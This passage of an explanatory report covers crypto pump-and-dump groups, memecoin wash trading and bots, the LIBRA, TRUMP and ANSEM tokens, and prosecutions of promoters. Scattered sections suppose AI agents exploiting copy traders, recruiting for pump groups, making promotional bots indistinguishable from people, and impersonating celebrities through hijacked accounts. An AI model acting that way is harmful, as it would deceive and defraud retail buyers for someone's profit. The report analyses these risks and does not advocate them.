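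The price rises differ so much partly because the researchers measured different things. Most of the pumps in the first row took place on Yobit, a small exchange with many obscure coins, and the 65% is the rise from each pump's start to its peak. Hamrick and colleagues used prices averaged over many exchanges, which makes a jump on one exchange look smaller. They also included groups that posted a coin and a target price without a countdown. Those groups accounted for 88% of the Telegram pumps and achieved a median rise of 4.1%, compared with 7.7% for groups that openly announced a pump.

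Even these small figures may be too high. Hamrick and colleagues used the largest five-minute price rise within two days before or after each announcement, and a volatile coin will usually jump at some point in four days even without a pump.

### Who made the money

The organisers bought first. Li and colleagues report that prices typically began to rise several minutes before the announcement, by about 5% on the exchanges and 20% on PancakeSwap. They call everyone who bought in the ten minutes before the announcement an insider, including organisers and members who had paid, or recruited others, to hear the coin's name early.

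On the exchanges, insiders could earn about 18% by selling ten seconds after the announcement. Someone who bought in the first ten seconds could earn 6.5% at best, and after twenty seconds the average buyer could no longer profit. These are estimates because those exchanges do not publish who made each trade. On PancakeSwap, where records identify wallets, insiders earned 152% on average, and purchases in the first thirty seconds were also profitable on average.

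Fast buyers did worse in another calculation in the same paper, which divides each wallet's profit over the whole pump by the most it had invested. Even those who started buying within twenty seconds lost 9.5% on average. Some of them presumably bought again near the top. Those who started later lost 41%, and they made up 95% of the 88,556 cases.

Profit per pump, for organisers or insiders as a group, works out as follows.

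| Study | Market | Calculation | Profit per pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhawan and Putniņš | Binance and Yobit | $6.04 million ÷ 355 | About $17,000 |
| Li and colleagues | Binance, Bittrex and Yobit | 1 bitcoin | About $10,000 |
| Xu and Livshits | Binance, Bittrex, Cryptopia and Yobit | 199.52 bitcoin × $5,715 ÷ 348 | About $3,300 |
| Li and colleagues | PancakeSwap | 2.9 Binance Coin | About $1,300 |

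These averages hide large differences between exchanges. At the same bitcoin price, Xu and Livshits' figures imply a profit of about $16,700 per pump on Binance, already a very large exchange, but $1,400 on Cryptopia and $310 on Yobit. Binance accounted for 15% of the pumps in their calculation and 75% of the profit.

A group that ran one pump a week at these rates would make between $68,000 and $880,000 a year. Few groups can have made close to $880,000, since the 1,496 PancakeSwap pumps brought insiders about $1.9 million in total. These pumps were announced on 123 Telegram channels, so insiders made an average of roughly $16,000 per channel over sixteen months, which the organisers had to share with their paying members. Income was probably very uneven, since Hamrick and colleagues found that six channels ran more than 70% of the Telegram pumps.

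Organisers also charged for early notice of a pump, and this income did not depend on selling coins at a good price. La Morgia and colleagues found groups charging between 0.01 and 0.1 bitcoin, or about $310 to $3,100 at the January 2021 price. Nobody has measured how much these fees brought in overall.

### Why people join a game most of them lose

The organisers' advantage was common knowledge. Dhawan and Putniņš read the messages for 70 pumps and found none that described the coin as undervalued. So the usual account of a pump and dump, in which the promoter deceives buyers about an asset's value, does not explain the members' behaviour.

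Their model of a pump shows why joining is a bad bet. Suppose each purchase of one coin raises the price by 20 cents and each sale lowers it by the same amount. A coin costs $5, and the organisers buy 10, which takes the price to $7. Then 100 members buy one each, which takes it to $27. Everyone sells in a random order, and the price returns to $5. The average member's loss is

β × (M + 2) / 2

where β is the price change per trade and M is the number of coins the organisers bought first. Here it is $0.20 × 12 / 2, or $1.20. The members together lose $120, of which $100 goes to the organisers, before their own trading costs, and $20 goes on the members' trading costs.

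Faster members can still profit, but their gains add to the slower members' losses. Dhawan and Putniņš suggest two reasons why the slower ones join anyway. Some are overconfident and expect to sell closer to the peak than they will. Others are gambling. A single pump is roughly as likely to bring a gain as a loss, but someone who keeps playing until they are rich or broke has a small chance of a large win, as in a lottery. In the paper's example, a gambler with $6 would prefer to continue until they have either $245 or nothing. Under the paper's model, the chance of reaching $245 is just under 1%, so the gambler ends up with about $2.26 on average. People who give small chances too much weight may still find this attractive.

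The evidence for this account is reasonable but indirect. More people took part when a group's last two pumps had gone well, and when betting on Bitcoin gambling sites was heavier. Good recent results could also attract people who were judging the group by its record.

Li and colleagues had a better test because they could follow individual wallets. Owners who traded often and bought very low-priced coins were more likely to join pumps. Only about 10% of participants joined the same channel's next pump, but late buyers who had made money were 14 percentage points more likely to return than those who had lost money. The lucky late buyers then did worse in the next pump than the unlucky ones, largely because more of them took part.

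Organisers encouraged members to hope for large gains. The average target they announced on the exchanges was a rise of 212%, far more than most pumps achieved. Xu and Livshits note that the review posted after a pump usually gave only the starting price and the peak, prices at which hardly any member could have traded.

Pump groups also wanted buyers from outside the group, who might not know that a pump was under way. In 27 of the 70 pumps whose messages Dhawan and Putniņš read, the group asked members to hold the coin longer so that outsiders had time to buy. La Morgia and colleagues collected examples of the groups' publicity, including a supposed $50 million investment by the chip company Nvidia in a coin called Gridcoin. Some pumps therefore involved deception, mainly of people who had not joined the group.

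### What kept the profits small

The coins whose prices were easiest to raise had very little money in them. On 14 November 2018, at least four channels, the largest with 12,333 members, pumped BVB, an abandoned coin named after a German football club. The price tripled, but total trading in the first fifteen minutes was 1.41 bitcoin, or about $8,000 at the average price Xu and Livshits use. Organisers who wanted to sell more than that needed a bigger coin, whose price was harder to raise. In Xu and Livshits's data, organisers' return was 57% on Cryptopia and 15% on Binance.

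A larger starting position doesn't solve the problem, because each extra coin the organisers buy raises the price that members pay. In the model, members' expected loss rises with the size of that position, so an organiser who buys too much drives away the people who are supposed to buy.

Speed was another constraint. The first BVB purchase went through within a second of the announcement. The slowest of the four channels posted the coin's name 19 seconds after the fastest, when the price had already peaked, so anyone relying on it had no chance of a profit. Competitors could also buy the coin before the organisers had finished. Xu and Livshits trained a statistical model to predict the next coin from its recent trading. In a test covering 60 pumps, it made nine picks, all correct, for a simulated return of 60%, but the gain was less than one bitcoin over two and a half months because the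 coins were so thinly traded. Some organisers postponed a pump when the coin's price moved unexpectedly beforehand.

Members learned to distrust the pumps, or at least stopped taking part. More than half of the channels that Xu and Livshits could still find had posted nothing for a month. The BVB pump produced only 322 trades, although the largest channel alone had over 12,000 members. Hamrick and colleagues found that the median price jump fell from 6.4% in January 2018 to 3.2% in June on Telegram, and from 5.4% to 2.2% on Discord. The decline came from groups that hid what they were doing. Openly announced pumps worked about as well in June as in February, perhaps because their members saw them as a game and did not feel cheated.

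An organiser can survive this turnover as long as new people keep arriving. That may be why groups sent the signal earlier to members who brought in recruits. Big Pump Signal offered a ten-second head start for 250 invitations, according to La Morgia and colleagues, a useful lead in such a short race. Li and colleagues found that insiders in larger groups earned more per pump, partly because a large group could move the prices of more heavily traded coins.

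Exchanges could have detected and stopped many of these pumps, but they had little reason to try, since they earned fees on the extra trading. Yobit even ran its own pumps. None of the three exchanges that Li and colleagues studied required customers to prove their identity at the time. In November 2017, Bittrex threatened to close the accounts of people who took part in pumps. Groups then cancelled many planned pumps, and the number on Bittrex fell sharply. Coins listed on Bittrex gained between 6% and 15% relative to similar coins elsewhere, which suggests that ordinary traders preferred a market with fewer pumps.

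Software for spotting pumps also exists. La Morgia and colleagues built a detector that recognises a pump within 25 seconds from the rush of orders to buy at any price. It scored 94.5% on a measure that penalises both missed pumps and false alarms. Twenty-five seconds would have been too late to protect people who bought ChatCoin or BVB at the peak, but it is well under the median time of a minute and a half. A pool such as PancakeSwap's has no staff to close a trader's account, so a detector there could do little more than warn people.

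### Artificial trading in memecoins

Many memecoin promoters fake the appearance of a crowd instead of gathering a real one and telling it what to buy, as pump groups do. Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, collected 34,988 memecoins in October 2024 and followed their prices for three months. Of the 707 that more than doubled, 82.6% showed signs of artificial growth. These included wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a token look actively traded, and small purchases that raised the price sharply because the trading pool held so little money.

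Such tricks make money only if other people respond. In Mongardini and Mei's data, 62.9% of the high-return tokens whose promoters cashed out at buyers' expense had first shown artificial growth. Among tokens that listing sites had removed, the figure was 86.7%.

This is good evidence that a large rise in a memecoin is rarely just a sign of popularity. It is weaker evidence that the artificial trading caused the rise. The same tricks may be nearly as common among tokens that didn't rise much, and the researchers' indicators included concentrated ownership, which can have innocent explanations.

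### Copy traders

Instead of acting on messages, some buyers now use copy trading, in which software automatically repeats the trades of another wallet, usually one with a record of large profits. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes copy trading as the main way into memecoin markets and shows that the copier always pays more than the copied wallet.

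The pool from the report's first example, with $400,000 and 50 million tokens, illustrates why. A wallet that buys 10 million tokens pays $100,000. A copier who buys the same number immediately afterward pays $166,667. If nobody else trades and the wallet sells first, it receives $166,667 and the copier then sells for $100,000. The copier loses $66,667, which is the wallet's profit.

A wallet's owner can therefore make money from copiers even if every token the owner chooses is worthless. An AI agent could do this without persuading anyone, because its followers' software would buy whatever it bought. It would first need a public wallet with a good trading record, and most agents' results so far would not attract many copiers. A dishonest owner can fake a good record by spreading losing trades across other wallets.

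Luo and colleagues looked for four kinds of bot in 6,000 memecoins from Pump.fun. In about a quarter of them, wallets other than the creator's bought in the same block as the launch, which the researchers take as a sign that the creator controlled those wallets too. Sniper bots were widespread. Neither kind of bot made much difference to how high a token's price went or how long it lasted, so they probably mainly affected who profited.

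The other two kinds of bot try to attract attention. Bump bots repeatedly buy and sell the same amount, because each trade moves a token to Pump.fun's front page. Comment bots post enthusiastic slogans. Tokens with either kind tended to reach higher peaks and fade more slowly. This may be partly because tokens that are already popular attract more bots. Popular tokens were also more likely to be labelled as having comment bots, because they get more comments and two bot-like comments were enough for the label.

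The same paper tests a defence built from three AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, that judge the token, the wallet and the timing. On past data, the wallets they selected earned an average of 14% per token, and someone copying the trades immediately would have earned 3%. Copiers would have lost money with every other method tested. But the calculation doesn't account for wallet owners who respond to their copiers in order to exploit them.

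### What ordinary scripts already did

Most of the mechanical work in these markets was automated before anyone connected a language model to a crypto wallet. Some programs bought coins within a second of an announcement. Others traded on price differences between exchanges, which spread a pump beyond the exchange the group had targeted. When a group pumped the coin Streamr DATAcoin on Binance in September 2018, its price also rose by about 60% on Bitfinex, according to La Morgia and colleagues. On Discord, bots issued invitation links and counted each member's recruits.

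Automated promotion also predates AI agents. Hamrick and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that software posted many of the tweets about pumped coins. They also describe an experiment by Krafft, Della Penna and Pentland (2018), whose bots made trades worth pennies in 217 cryptocurrency markets and set off large price swings.

A language model would add little to the race to buy, where a simple script is faster. It could help by reading the coin's name, which organisers often posted as a distorted picture that programs of the time could not read. But a model that took several seconds to answer would lose much of the speed advantage.

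AI agents are better suited to recruiting members. Pump groups lost most of their participants after one round, and relied on advertisements and on members pestering other people to replace them. A model could talk to thousands of possible recruits at once, answer their doubts and keep a group's chat lively between pumps. If larger groups do earn more, this would make money for whoever ran one, although it wouldn't make the coins easier to sell.

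Language models could also make promotion harder to recognise. Luo and colleagues identified comment bots by their stock phrases and by their failure to respond to anyone else. A language model can reply to what a person has just written, so a lack of stock phrases would no longer be much evidence that a token's admirers were human.

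## Tokens promoted by famous people: LIBRA, TRUMP and ANSEM

Famous people already have an audience, so they don't have to keep recruiting members as pump groups do. Three tokens show roughly how much such an audience is worth. Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, promoted LIBRA in February 2025. Donald Trump launched TRUMP in January 2025, three days before he returned to office. ANSEM is named after a crypto influencer, and its price collapsed in November 2026 when someone sold the contents of his wallet.

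### LIBRA's first hours

On the evening of 14 February 2025, Milei posted on X about a private project that would fund small Argentine businesses, and gave the address of its token, LIBRA, which had gone on sale minutes earlier. Some traders suspected that someone had hacked his account, but the post stayed up and the price climbed to nearly $5. The market capitalisation reached about $4.5 billion in under an hour. The token then lost more than 85% of its value within a few hours. Milei deleted the post after about five hours and said he had not known the details of the project.

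The blockchain tracker Lookonchain identified eight wallets linked to the token's team that took out about $107 million that night, largely through the trading pool. The team had stocked the pool with LIBRA tokens and almost no money, so nearly all the dollars in it came from buyers. The team then withdrew dollars and collected the pool's trading fees. With fewer dollars left in the pool, each later sale pushed the price down further.

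Nansen, an analysis company, looked at 15,430 wallets that gained or lost more than $1,000 on LIBRA. About 86% of them lost money, a total of $251 million and an average of roughly $18,800 each. The other 2,101 wallets gained $180 million. The $71 million difference is somewhat less than the team's reported withdrawals, but about as close as one could expect because the count leaves out small wallets.

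The team's $107 million was 2.4% of the peak market capitalisation, but it was a large return on one post. None of it is known to have gone to Milei. Hayden Davis, an American businessman who called himself the token's "launch adviser", has acknowledged holding close to $100 million after the crash and denies wrongdoing, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Argentinian judge drops fraud investigation into Milei over crypto scandal* (2026).

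### The LIBRA cases in court

Nobody has been convicted over LIBRA, and by November 2026 most of the legal cases had gone the promoters' way.

In New York, investors brought a class action against Davis and others. In May 2025, Judge Jennifer Rochon froze about $58 million linked to the launch. This was possible because the money was in USDC, a dollar-pegged token whose issuer can block any wallet. She lifted the freeze that August. Around the start of October 2026, she dismissed the suit and refused to let the investors file a new version, according to Política Argentina's *La Justicia de Nueva York cerró la causa contra Hayden Davis* (2026). Los Andes' *Causa LIBRA* stresses that she found the investors' arguments insufficient and did not decide whether there had been a fraud. The investors were considering an appeal.

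The Argentine criminal inquiry moved slowly. Perfil's *A casi un año y medio del tuit que lanzó la cripto* (2026) reported in July that the court had still not called direct witnesses seventeen months after the post, though the judge had just frozen some accounts to identify their owners. The United States refused Argentina's request for help because it saw no evidence of a crime, according to Alconada Mon's *El gobierno de EE.UU. no ve que en el caso $LIBRA haya* (2026). The US government argued that cryptocurrencies are speculative assets and that a politician does not lure people into a trap just by promoting one on social media.

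On 23 October 2026 Judge Marcelo Martínez de Giorgi ended the inquiry into Milei, his sister Karina and nine others, including Davis. He accepted that the president's position might have given the launch "greater impact", but ruled that investors' losses and a price that rose and fell were not enough to establish fraud.

The case is still being contested. An investor, Juan Patricio Marchetto, filed an appeal, according to NoticiasNet's *Caso $LIBRA* (2026), and ANDigital's *Causa $LIBRA* (2026) reports another from the prosecutors who handle administrative investigations. On 4 November the country's highest criminal court agreed, by two votes to one, to review whether two other investors can take part in the case. Perfil's *Casación abrió una puerta en la causa $LIBRA* (2026) notes that this decision doesn't reopen the investigation or cancel the dismissal. If the two investors win, they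 could press for the case to resume.

These rulings depended on what prosecutors and investors could show about intent, so they don't make every celebrity promotion legal. But they suggest that it is hard to hold promoters responsible when they make few specific promises and no one can show they received money.

### What TRUMP earned and who lost

TRUMP went on sale on 17 January 2025 and reached its highest price, about $75, two days later. With 200 million tokens in circulation, its market capitalisation was then about $15 billion. Two companies, one of them an affiliate of the Trump Organization, owned another 800 million tokens and were to receive them gradually over three years.

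The team could therefore earn money both by selling tokens and from fees on other people's trades. The analysis company Chainalysis put the fees at about $320 million by May 2025. Trump himself earned $636 million from the coin, which *Trump memecoin cost investors $3.8B as president earned $636M* (Dina, 2026) describes as royalties. His financial disclosure for 2025 lists $1.4 billion of crypto income in total. *Official Trump team extracts up to $1.1 billion in profits* (Paul L., 2026) estimates the whole team's profits at $779.4 million to $1.16 billion. The range is wide because the estimate depends on guesses about which wallets belong to the team and what it did with its tokens.

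According to Nansen's figures, which Dina also reports, 988,905 TRUMP buyers lost $3.81 billion, an average of about $3,850 each. The Jerusalem Post's *While Donald Trump cashed in* reports that about two thirds of the wallets that bought the coin were at a loss. Together these figures imply that about 1.5 million wallets bought TRUMP and about half a million of them broke even or made money. Sunil (2026), in *Nearly 1 million Trump memecoin buyers lost $3.8 billion, analysis finds*, reports that a small group of traders gained nearly $4 billion, so most of the gains went to far fewer people than that half million.

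Those totals must be incomplete, since memecoin traders as a group cannot come out ahead. The winners' $4 billion may include gains in the team's own wallets or paper gains on unsold tokens. Some of it may also have come from customers of large exchanges, whose individual trades do not appear on the blockchain.

### Dinner for the largest holders

On 23 April 2025, with TRUMP's price far below its peak, the project announced that the 220 people with the largest average holdings between then and 12 May would have dinner with Trump at his golf club outside Washington. The top 25 would also attend a private reception. The token's price rose by more than 50% after the announcement. CNBC reported, citing Chainalysis data, that the burst of trading brought the token's insiders nearly $900,000 in fees in two days.

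The analysis company Inca Digital estimated that the winners had spent about $148 million on the token, an average of roughly $670,000 per seat. Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, ranked first, with around $20 million worth. Three months earlier, the SEC had asked a court to pause its fraud case against him. The case was paused well before the dinner was announced, so the timing doesn't show that his holding benefited him.

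At least one buyer publicly treated TRUMP as a means of lobbying. Freight Technologies, a logistics company that works across the US–Mexico border, announced that it would raise up to $20 million to buy the token, and its chief executive described this as an effective way to argue for free trade between the two countries.

Trump and the token's buyers influenced each other. His fame attracted buyers, who made him money through fees and higher prices. Buying a lot of the token then got a person into the same room as the president. Large holders could also matter to him because his companies still owned most of the supply, so a big purchase raised the paper value of their tokens and a big sale would lower it.

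Attending the dinner cost token holders less than the headline sums suggest. The contest ranked people by their holdings, and they could sell when it closed, ten days before the dinner. Their cost was the trading fees plus any fall in the token's price, which would have been larger if all 220 guests tried to sell at once. They also got limited access to Trump, who spoke for less than half an hour and then left. There is no public evidence that most guests spoke with him privately.

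An AI agent could buy or sell this kind of access. With enough money, it could buy a high place in a ranking like this one, because the ranking is a list of wallets. But a person would have to attend in its place and pass the background check required of guests. An agent with an audience could sell access to itself. AIXBT's project did something similar by reserving its research terminal for large holders. But access to a popular chatbot is worth much less than access to a president, so this income would probably be small unless the agent knew or controlled something valuable.

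### ANSEM and the emptied wallet

Ansem is the online name of Zion Thomas, a memecoin trader with a large following on X. His token, The Black Bull (ANSEM), began trading in June 2026 and reached a market capitalisation of $426 million on 6 July. By late November it had lost at least 90% of that value.

At about 9am UTC on 24 November, a wallet belonging to Thomas started selling. *Ansem says multimillion-dollar token dump was caused by hack* (Lyon, 2026) reports that it sold $2.15 million worth of ANSEM and that the price fell by almost 60%. *Ansem denies involvement in $2.57 million wallet drain* (Baird, 2026) reports that the seller eventually gathered $2.57 million of USDC at one address.

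ANSEM probably accounted for only part of the money. The Korean news report *앤셈 지갑 215만 USDC 해킹 주장…분석가들은 “패턴이 해킹과 안 맞는다” 반박* (채, 2026) counts 877 sales across 124 tokens, for a total of about $2 million. The size of the price fall also suggests that other tokens contributed. Under the x × y = k rule for liquidity pools, sales that cut the price by 60% remove about 37% of the money in the pool. If ANSEM alone had brought in $2.15 million, its pool would have held about $5.8 million beforehand. Basis Desk's *Ansem Solana Wallet Drained of $2.57M in Key Breach* (2026) puts the token's market capitalisation just before the fall at $15.2 million, so the pool would have contained more than a third of all ANSEM tokens, which is possible but unusual.

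That market capitalisation is uncertain. Basis Desk, whose articles are AI-generated, reports that it fell to $6.3 million. *Ansem pauses Discord server after blaming hack for token sales* (Lyon, 2026) reports that six days later it stood at $17 million and had not recovered. If both the $17 million and the 60% fall are right, the figure before the sale was closer to $42 million.

### Theft or exit

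Thomas said an intruder had got into his account at Bullpen, a trading platform where he had stored the wallet's private key. Many of his followers thought he had sold the tokens himself.

The main evidence against him came from the analyst MLM. An hour before the selling began, a dormant wallet that MLM had labelled as Thomas's a year earlier sent funds to the wallet that would receive the proceeds. Another analyst, Specter, pointed out that thieves normally move tokens to their own wallet before selling them, and could think of only two explanations, a physical attack or an insider.

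Thomas replied that an intruder who came in through Bullpen would also have had access to his other wallets on that account, which would explain the dormant wallet. The trader Fabiano responded to Specter's point by arguing that the seller sold random tokens one at a time, in 789 transactions by his count, whereas someone who had stolen the keys would have needed only a few. An intruder who had hijacked a logged-in session might have had to sell on the spot. Bullpen later said that the attacker had used an old system connected to Thomas's account and those of 18 other early testers. Thomas co-founded Bullpen, so it is not a neutral source.

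ZachXBT, the investigator who traced the takeover of Andy Ayrey's account, also doubted that this was an exit scam. He suggested that Thomas would have cashed out more discreetly, through side wallets. His opinion carries some weight because he had previously accused Thomas of promoting obscure tokens to his followers in something like a pump and dump. Theft seems somewhat more likely on this evidence, but nobody has publicly identified a thief, and the dormant wallet is still some reason to suspect Thomas.

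Because of the dispute, he turned off comments on X and posted very little. By 30 November, he had also paused his Discord server while he decided what to do with the project.

### The three compared

| | LIBRA | TRUMP | ANSEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from launch to peak | Under an hour | Two days | About three weeks |
| Peak market capitalisation | About $4.5 billion | About $15 billion | $426 million |
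| Insiders' takings | About $107 million | $779 million to $1.16 billion | Up to $2.57 million in the disputed sale |
| Buyers' losses | $251 million | $3.81 billion | No estimate |
| Takings as a share of losses | About 43% | 20% to 30% | – |
| What happened to the promoter | Criminal inquiry, since dismissed | Remained in office, with $636 million in income | Accusations of fraud, community paused |

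The shares are rough estimates because the losses leave out some wallets and the takings depend on who counts as an insider. The ANSEM sale also doesn't measure Thomas's earnings from his token, which may have been much higher in July.

Both presidents kept their careers after promoting tokens, and Milei's party won Argentina's midterm elections eight months after LIBRA crashed. Most of their voters never bought the tokens, but Thomas's audience is largely traders, who are the most likely to have lost money. An AI agent that promotes tokens would be in Thomas's position. It could open a new account under another name, but it would lose its followers.

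### Whether an unknown AI account could do the same

Truth Terminal started with almost no followers, but the token it promoted, GOAT, reached a peak market capitalisation three times ANSEM's and more than a quarter of LIBRA's. A token promoted by an AI account can therefore reach a market capitalisation in this range, though this has happened very rarely, and Truth Terminal had a lot of help from people.

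It is easier for an AI agent to match these tokens' market capitalisation than the cash taken out of them. Even at its peak, the bot's GOAT was worth only about as much on paper as ANSEM produced in cash, and Lobstar Wilde's wallet gained about a tenth of that amount. No AI agent is known to have taken out anything near $107 million.

Using someone else's fame is quicker, and thieves have often done it by taking over famous people's accounts. In February 2025 hackers used the X account of Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister of Malaysia, to promote a token called MALAYSIA. They reportedly made about $1.7 million, a little less than thieves made from Ayrey's account. In April 2025 other hackers took over the account of Lucy Powell, then leader of the House of Commons, and announced a "House of Commons Coin". The BBC reported that the coin had 34 transactions and made about £225.

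Timing probably explains much of the gap between Mahathir and Powell. The MALAYSIA token appeared less than three weeks after TRUMP, when traders had just seen that a coin from a national leader could be genuine. By April the market had cooled, and few memecoin traders would have been following a British minister.

Even the successful account takeovers brought in only about 2% of what LIBRA's team withdrew. An impostor has only until the owner or the platform intervenes, and buyers know that a surprising post may be fake. Milei's post was real, and he left it up for hours. For an AI agent, impersonation therefore looks like a more realistic way to make about a million dollars than becoming famous, but breaking into the account is hard. After that, a simple announcement and a token address are enough, so persuasive skill adds little.

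LIBRA suggests a more lucrative way to use someone else's fame. Davis was not well known, but his team got President Milei's endorsement through people who had access to him. Perfil identifies Mauricio Novelli as the man who brought Milei the business. An agent could write to thousands of celebrities and offer to do all the work of a launch, and some might accept. But it would again depend on people to win over a head of state, because that would take contacts and in-person meetings.

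## Prosecutions of people who pumped stocks and tokens

The LIBRA cases have so far failed largely because nobody could show that the promoters meant to defraud anyone. US authorities had more direct evidence of deception against a teenager who posted under invented names, a group of stock influencers, and firms that sold fake trading.

### Jonathan Lebed's message-board posts

Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey schoolboy, made $272,826 between August 1999 and February 2000 by promoting small stocks on Yahoo Finance message boards. He was 15 when he settled with the SEC in September 2000, in the agency's first case against a minor, according to the SEC (2000).

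The SEC's *Jonathan G. Lebed* (2000) describes eleven rounds of the same scheme. Lebed bought a large block of a rarely traded stock, which made up between 17% and 46% of that day's trading. After the market closed, he posted 200 to 300 identical messages under several invented names, and about as many the next morning. He then sold everything as the price rose, sometimes through an order he had placed in advance because he would be at school.

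On one day in late December 1999, only 100 shares of Man Sang Holdings traded. On 5 January 2000 Lebed bought 18,000 shares for between $1.375 and $2 each. Shortly before midnight he called the company "the most undervalued stock in history" and predicted a price above $20. More than a million shares traded the next day, and he sold his for about $4 each, roughly doubling his money. Three weeks later the price had fallen to about $2.25. He bought again, made the same prediction and earned another $37,901.

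Lebed's messages contained almost no information about the companies. They worked because there were hundreds of them, they seemed to come from many different people, and they were about stocks that hardly anyone was trading. A language model could easily produce the same number of messages without repeating itself.

Lebed settled by paying $285,000, his profit plus interest, with no additional fine, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The Associated Press' *Teen still profited after SEC fraud fine* reported that he kept about half a million dollars in other profits, so the trades in the case produced only about a third of his total profits.

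### The Atlas Trading influencers

In December 2022 federal prosecutors in Texas charged eight men with securities fraud. The men had over 1.5 million Twitter followers between them and ran Atlas Trading, a stock-trading community on Discord. They attracted followers partly by posting pictures of their profits and expensive lifestyles. According to the Department of Justice's *Eight Men Indicted for $114 Million Securities Fraud Scheme*, they made at least $114 million between January 2020 and April 2022 by talking up stocks they secretly planned to sell.

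The SEC (2022) filed a civil suit at the same time and put the profits at about $100 million. It alleged that seven of the men posted price targets, or announced that they were buying or holding a stock, and then sold as their followers bought. It accused the eighth, Daniel Knight, of helping them, partly by co-hosting a podcast that presented them as expert traders. The investigation began with a referral from the SEC's examiners, who inspect financial firms.

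Knight pleaded guilty in March 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al*. The other seven defendants deny the charges. Judge Andrew Hanen dismissed the indictment in March 2024, shortly before their trial.

Hanen relied on Ciminelli, a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that fraud must aim to deprive someone of money or property, not just of useful information. According to the Texas Lawbook, Hanen thought the influencers had only harmed their followers' right to make an informed decision. Dynamis, a law firm that defended one of the men, also credits an earlier ruling by the regional appeals court that prosecutors must prove an intent to both deceive and cheat. Cheating here means using deception to deprive someone of money or property, according to Vinson & Elkins, another law firm.

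This reasoning threatened pump-and-dump prosecutions in general, because buyers in such schemes normally get the asset they paid for at the market price. A former judge of the appeals court said in Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers’ Pump-and-Dump Appeal* (2025) that upholding the dismissal would be an "earthquake".

The appeals court reinstated the charges on 2 October 2025. By then the Supreme Court had ruled in Kousisis, a case about a contractor who lied to win public work, that tricking someone into handing over money is fraud even if they get something of equal value. Judge Engelhardt (2025), in *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu*, applied the same reasoning to the influencers' followers, who had allegedly spent their money because of lies. He also rejected the argument that the defendants wanted only to profit, not to hurt anyone.

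The law firm Quinn Emanuel objected that the ruling leaves unclear how a court should identify the "object" of a scheme. This is a problem in a stock market, where a follower's money goes to whoever is selling. Engelhardt noted that a victim's loss doesn't have to be the defendant's gain.

As of April 2026, the case had a new judge and no trial date, according to *Case Status*, a page on a website in the name of defendant Perry "PJ" Matlock. *Case Status* argues that posts such as "holding" or "$10+ IMO" are opinions or remarks about the speaker, not false claims about a company. No court has yet decided whether the posts were false, or whether they mattered enough to buyers to count as fraud.

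The argument is somewhat persuasive for price predictions, which most readers discount. It is weaker for claims about the speaker's own trades, since people who copy a trader would want to know that he is about to sell. In September 2025, a New York jury took less than four hours to find Steven Gallagher liable for securities fraud and manipulative trading after he promoted stocks to his Twitter followers, according to Securities Docket (2025). That was a civil case, which requires less proof than a criminal one. *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial* (Konnath, 2026) reports that a judge later refused a new trial in a $2.5 million case that appears to be the same one.

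### The FBI's own token

The FBI created NexFundAI, a fake crypto company with a website and a token that traded on Uniswap. Undercover agents posed as its promoters and approached firms that called themselves market makers. A genuine market maker constantly offers to buy and sell an asset so that others can trade it, but the firms the agents approached sold wash trading, or fake trading activity, generated by bots.

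The Department of Justice's *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud* announced in October 2024 that investigators had seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency and shut down bots that were trading about 60 tokens. Some of the defendants had worked on NexFundAI, while others had manipulated tokens with real buyers.

| Company | Business | Outcome |
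|---|---|---|
| Gotbit | Market maker | Pleaded guilty, forfeited about $23 million and had to close; founder sentenced to eight months |
| CLS Global | Market maker | Pleaded guilty, paid $428,059, three years' probation |
| MyTrade | Market maker | Founder pleaded guilty |
| ZM Quant | Market maker | Company and two employees charged |
| Saitama | Token issuer | Two people pleaded guilty, three others charged |
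| Robo Inu | Token issuer | Founder agreed to plead guilty |
| VZZN | Token issuer | Two people pleaded guilty |
| Lillian Finance | Token issuer | Founder charged |

The firms openly explained their methods to the undercover agents. According to the Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*, a CLS Global employee described an algorithm that traded from several wallets to make the activity look natural, and admitted, "I know that it's wash trading". MyTrade's founder, Liu Zhou, told the agents that other buyers had to lose money for the client to profit. His customers used a dashboard to choose how much fake trading they wanted each day. The Department of Justice said his guilty plea was the first by a crypto market maker.

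Faking activity was cheap. Fortune (2024) reports that one defendant asked for $2,000 upfront. Charltons Quantum reports that ZM Quant generated $4,600 of fake trades in NexFundAI over nine hours, which was 83.6% of the token's trading on Uniswap in that period. The firm inflated daily trading to billions of dollars for another client, whose exchange had complained about low volume.

Saitama, whose token's market capitalisation peaked at $7.5 billion, had the most to gain from such services. Prosecutors say its leaders secretly sold tokens for tens of millions of dollars in profit. The profit was roughly 1% of the token's peak value, somewhat less than the 2.4% of LIBRA's peak that its team took out. Saitama's leaders also bought small amounts through many wallets to create what one of them called "an illusion of massive buys and new holders".

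The sentences have been fairly light. The cryptocurrency firm Gotbit received tens of millions of dollars from clients between 2018 and 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison for its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, but he served no time beyond the about eight months he had already spent in custody, according to Reuters' *Russian cryptocurrency firm founder avoids further US prison time for fraud* (2025).

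The FBI has since repeated the operation with several more tokens. The IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026) announced charges in California against ten people from Gotbit and three other firms. Three of the ten, including two chief executives, had been extradited from Singapore. *Crypto 'Wash Trading' Co. Employee Ordered To Self-Deport* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a judge sentenced one of the ten to time served and ordered him to return to India, finding that he had played a "relatively minor role".

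### Why these sums are not typical

Prosecutors choose cases that are large, well documented or likely to deter others. Pump groups on Telegram and Discord averaged at most about $17,000 per pump. A group that ran one pump a week for as long as the Atlas scheme allegedly lasted would have made about $2 million, less than a fiftieth of the $114 million in the indictment. The $114 million is the prosecutors' own figure and has not been tested at trial.

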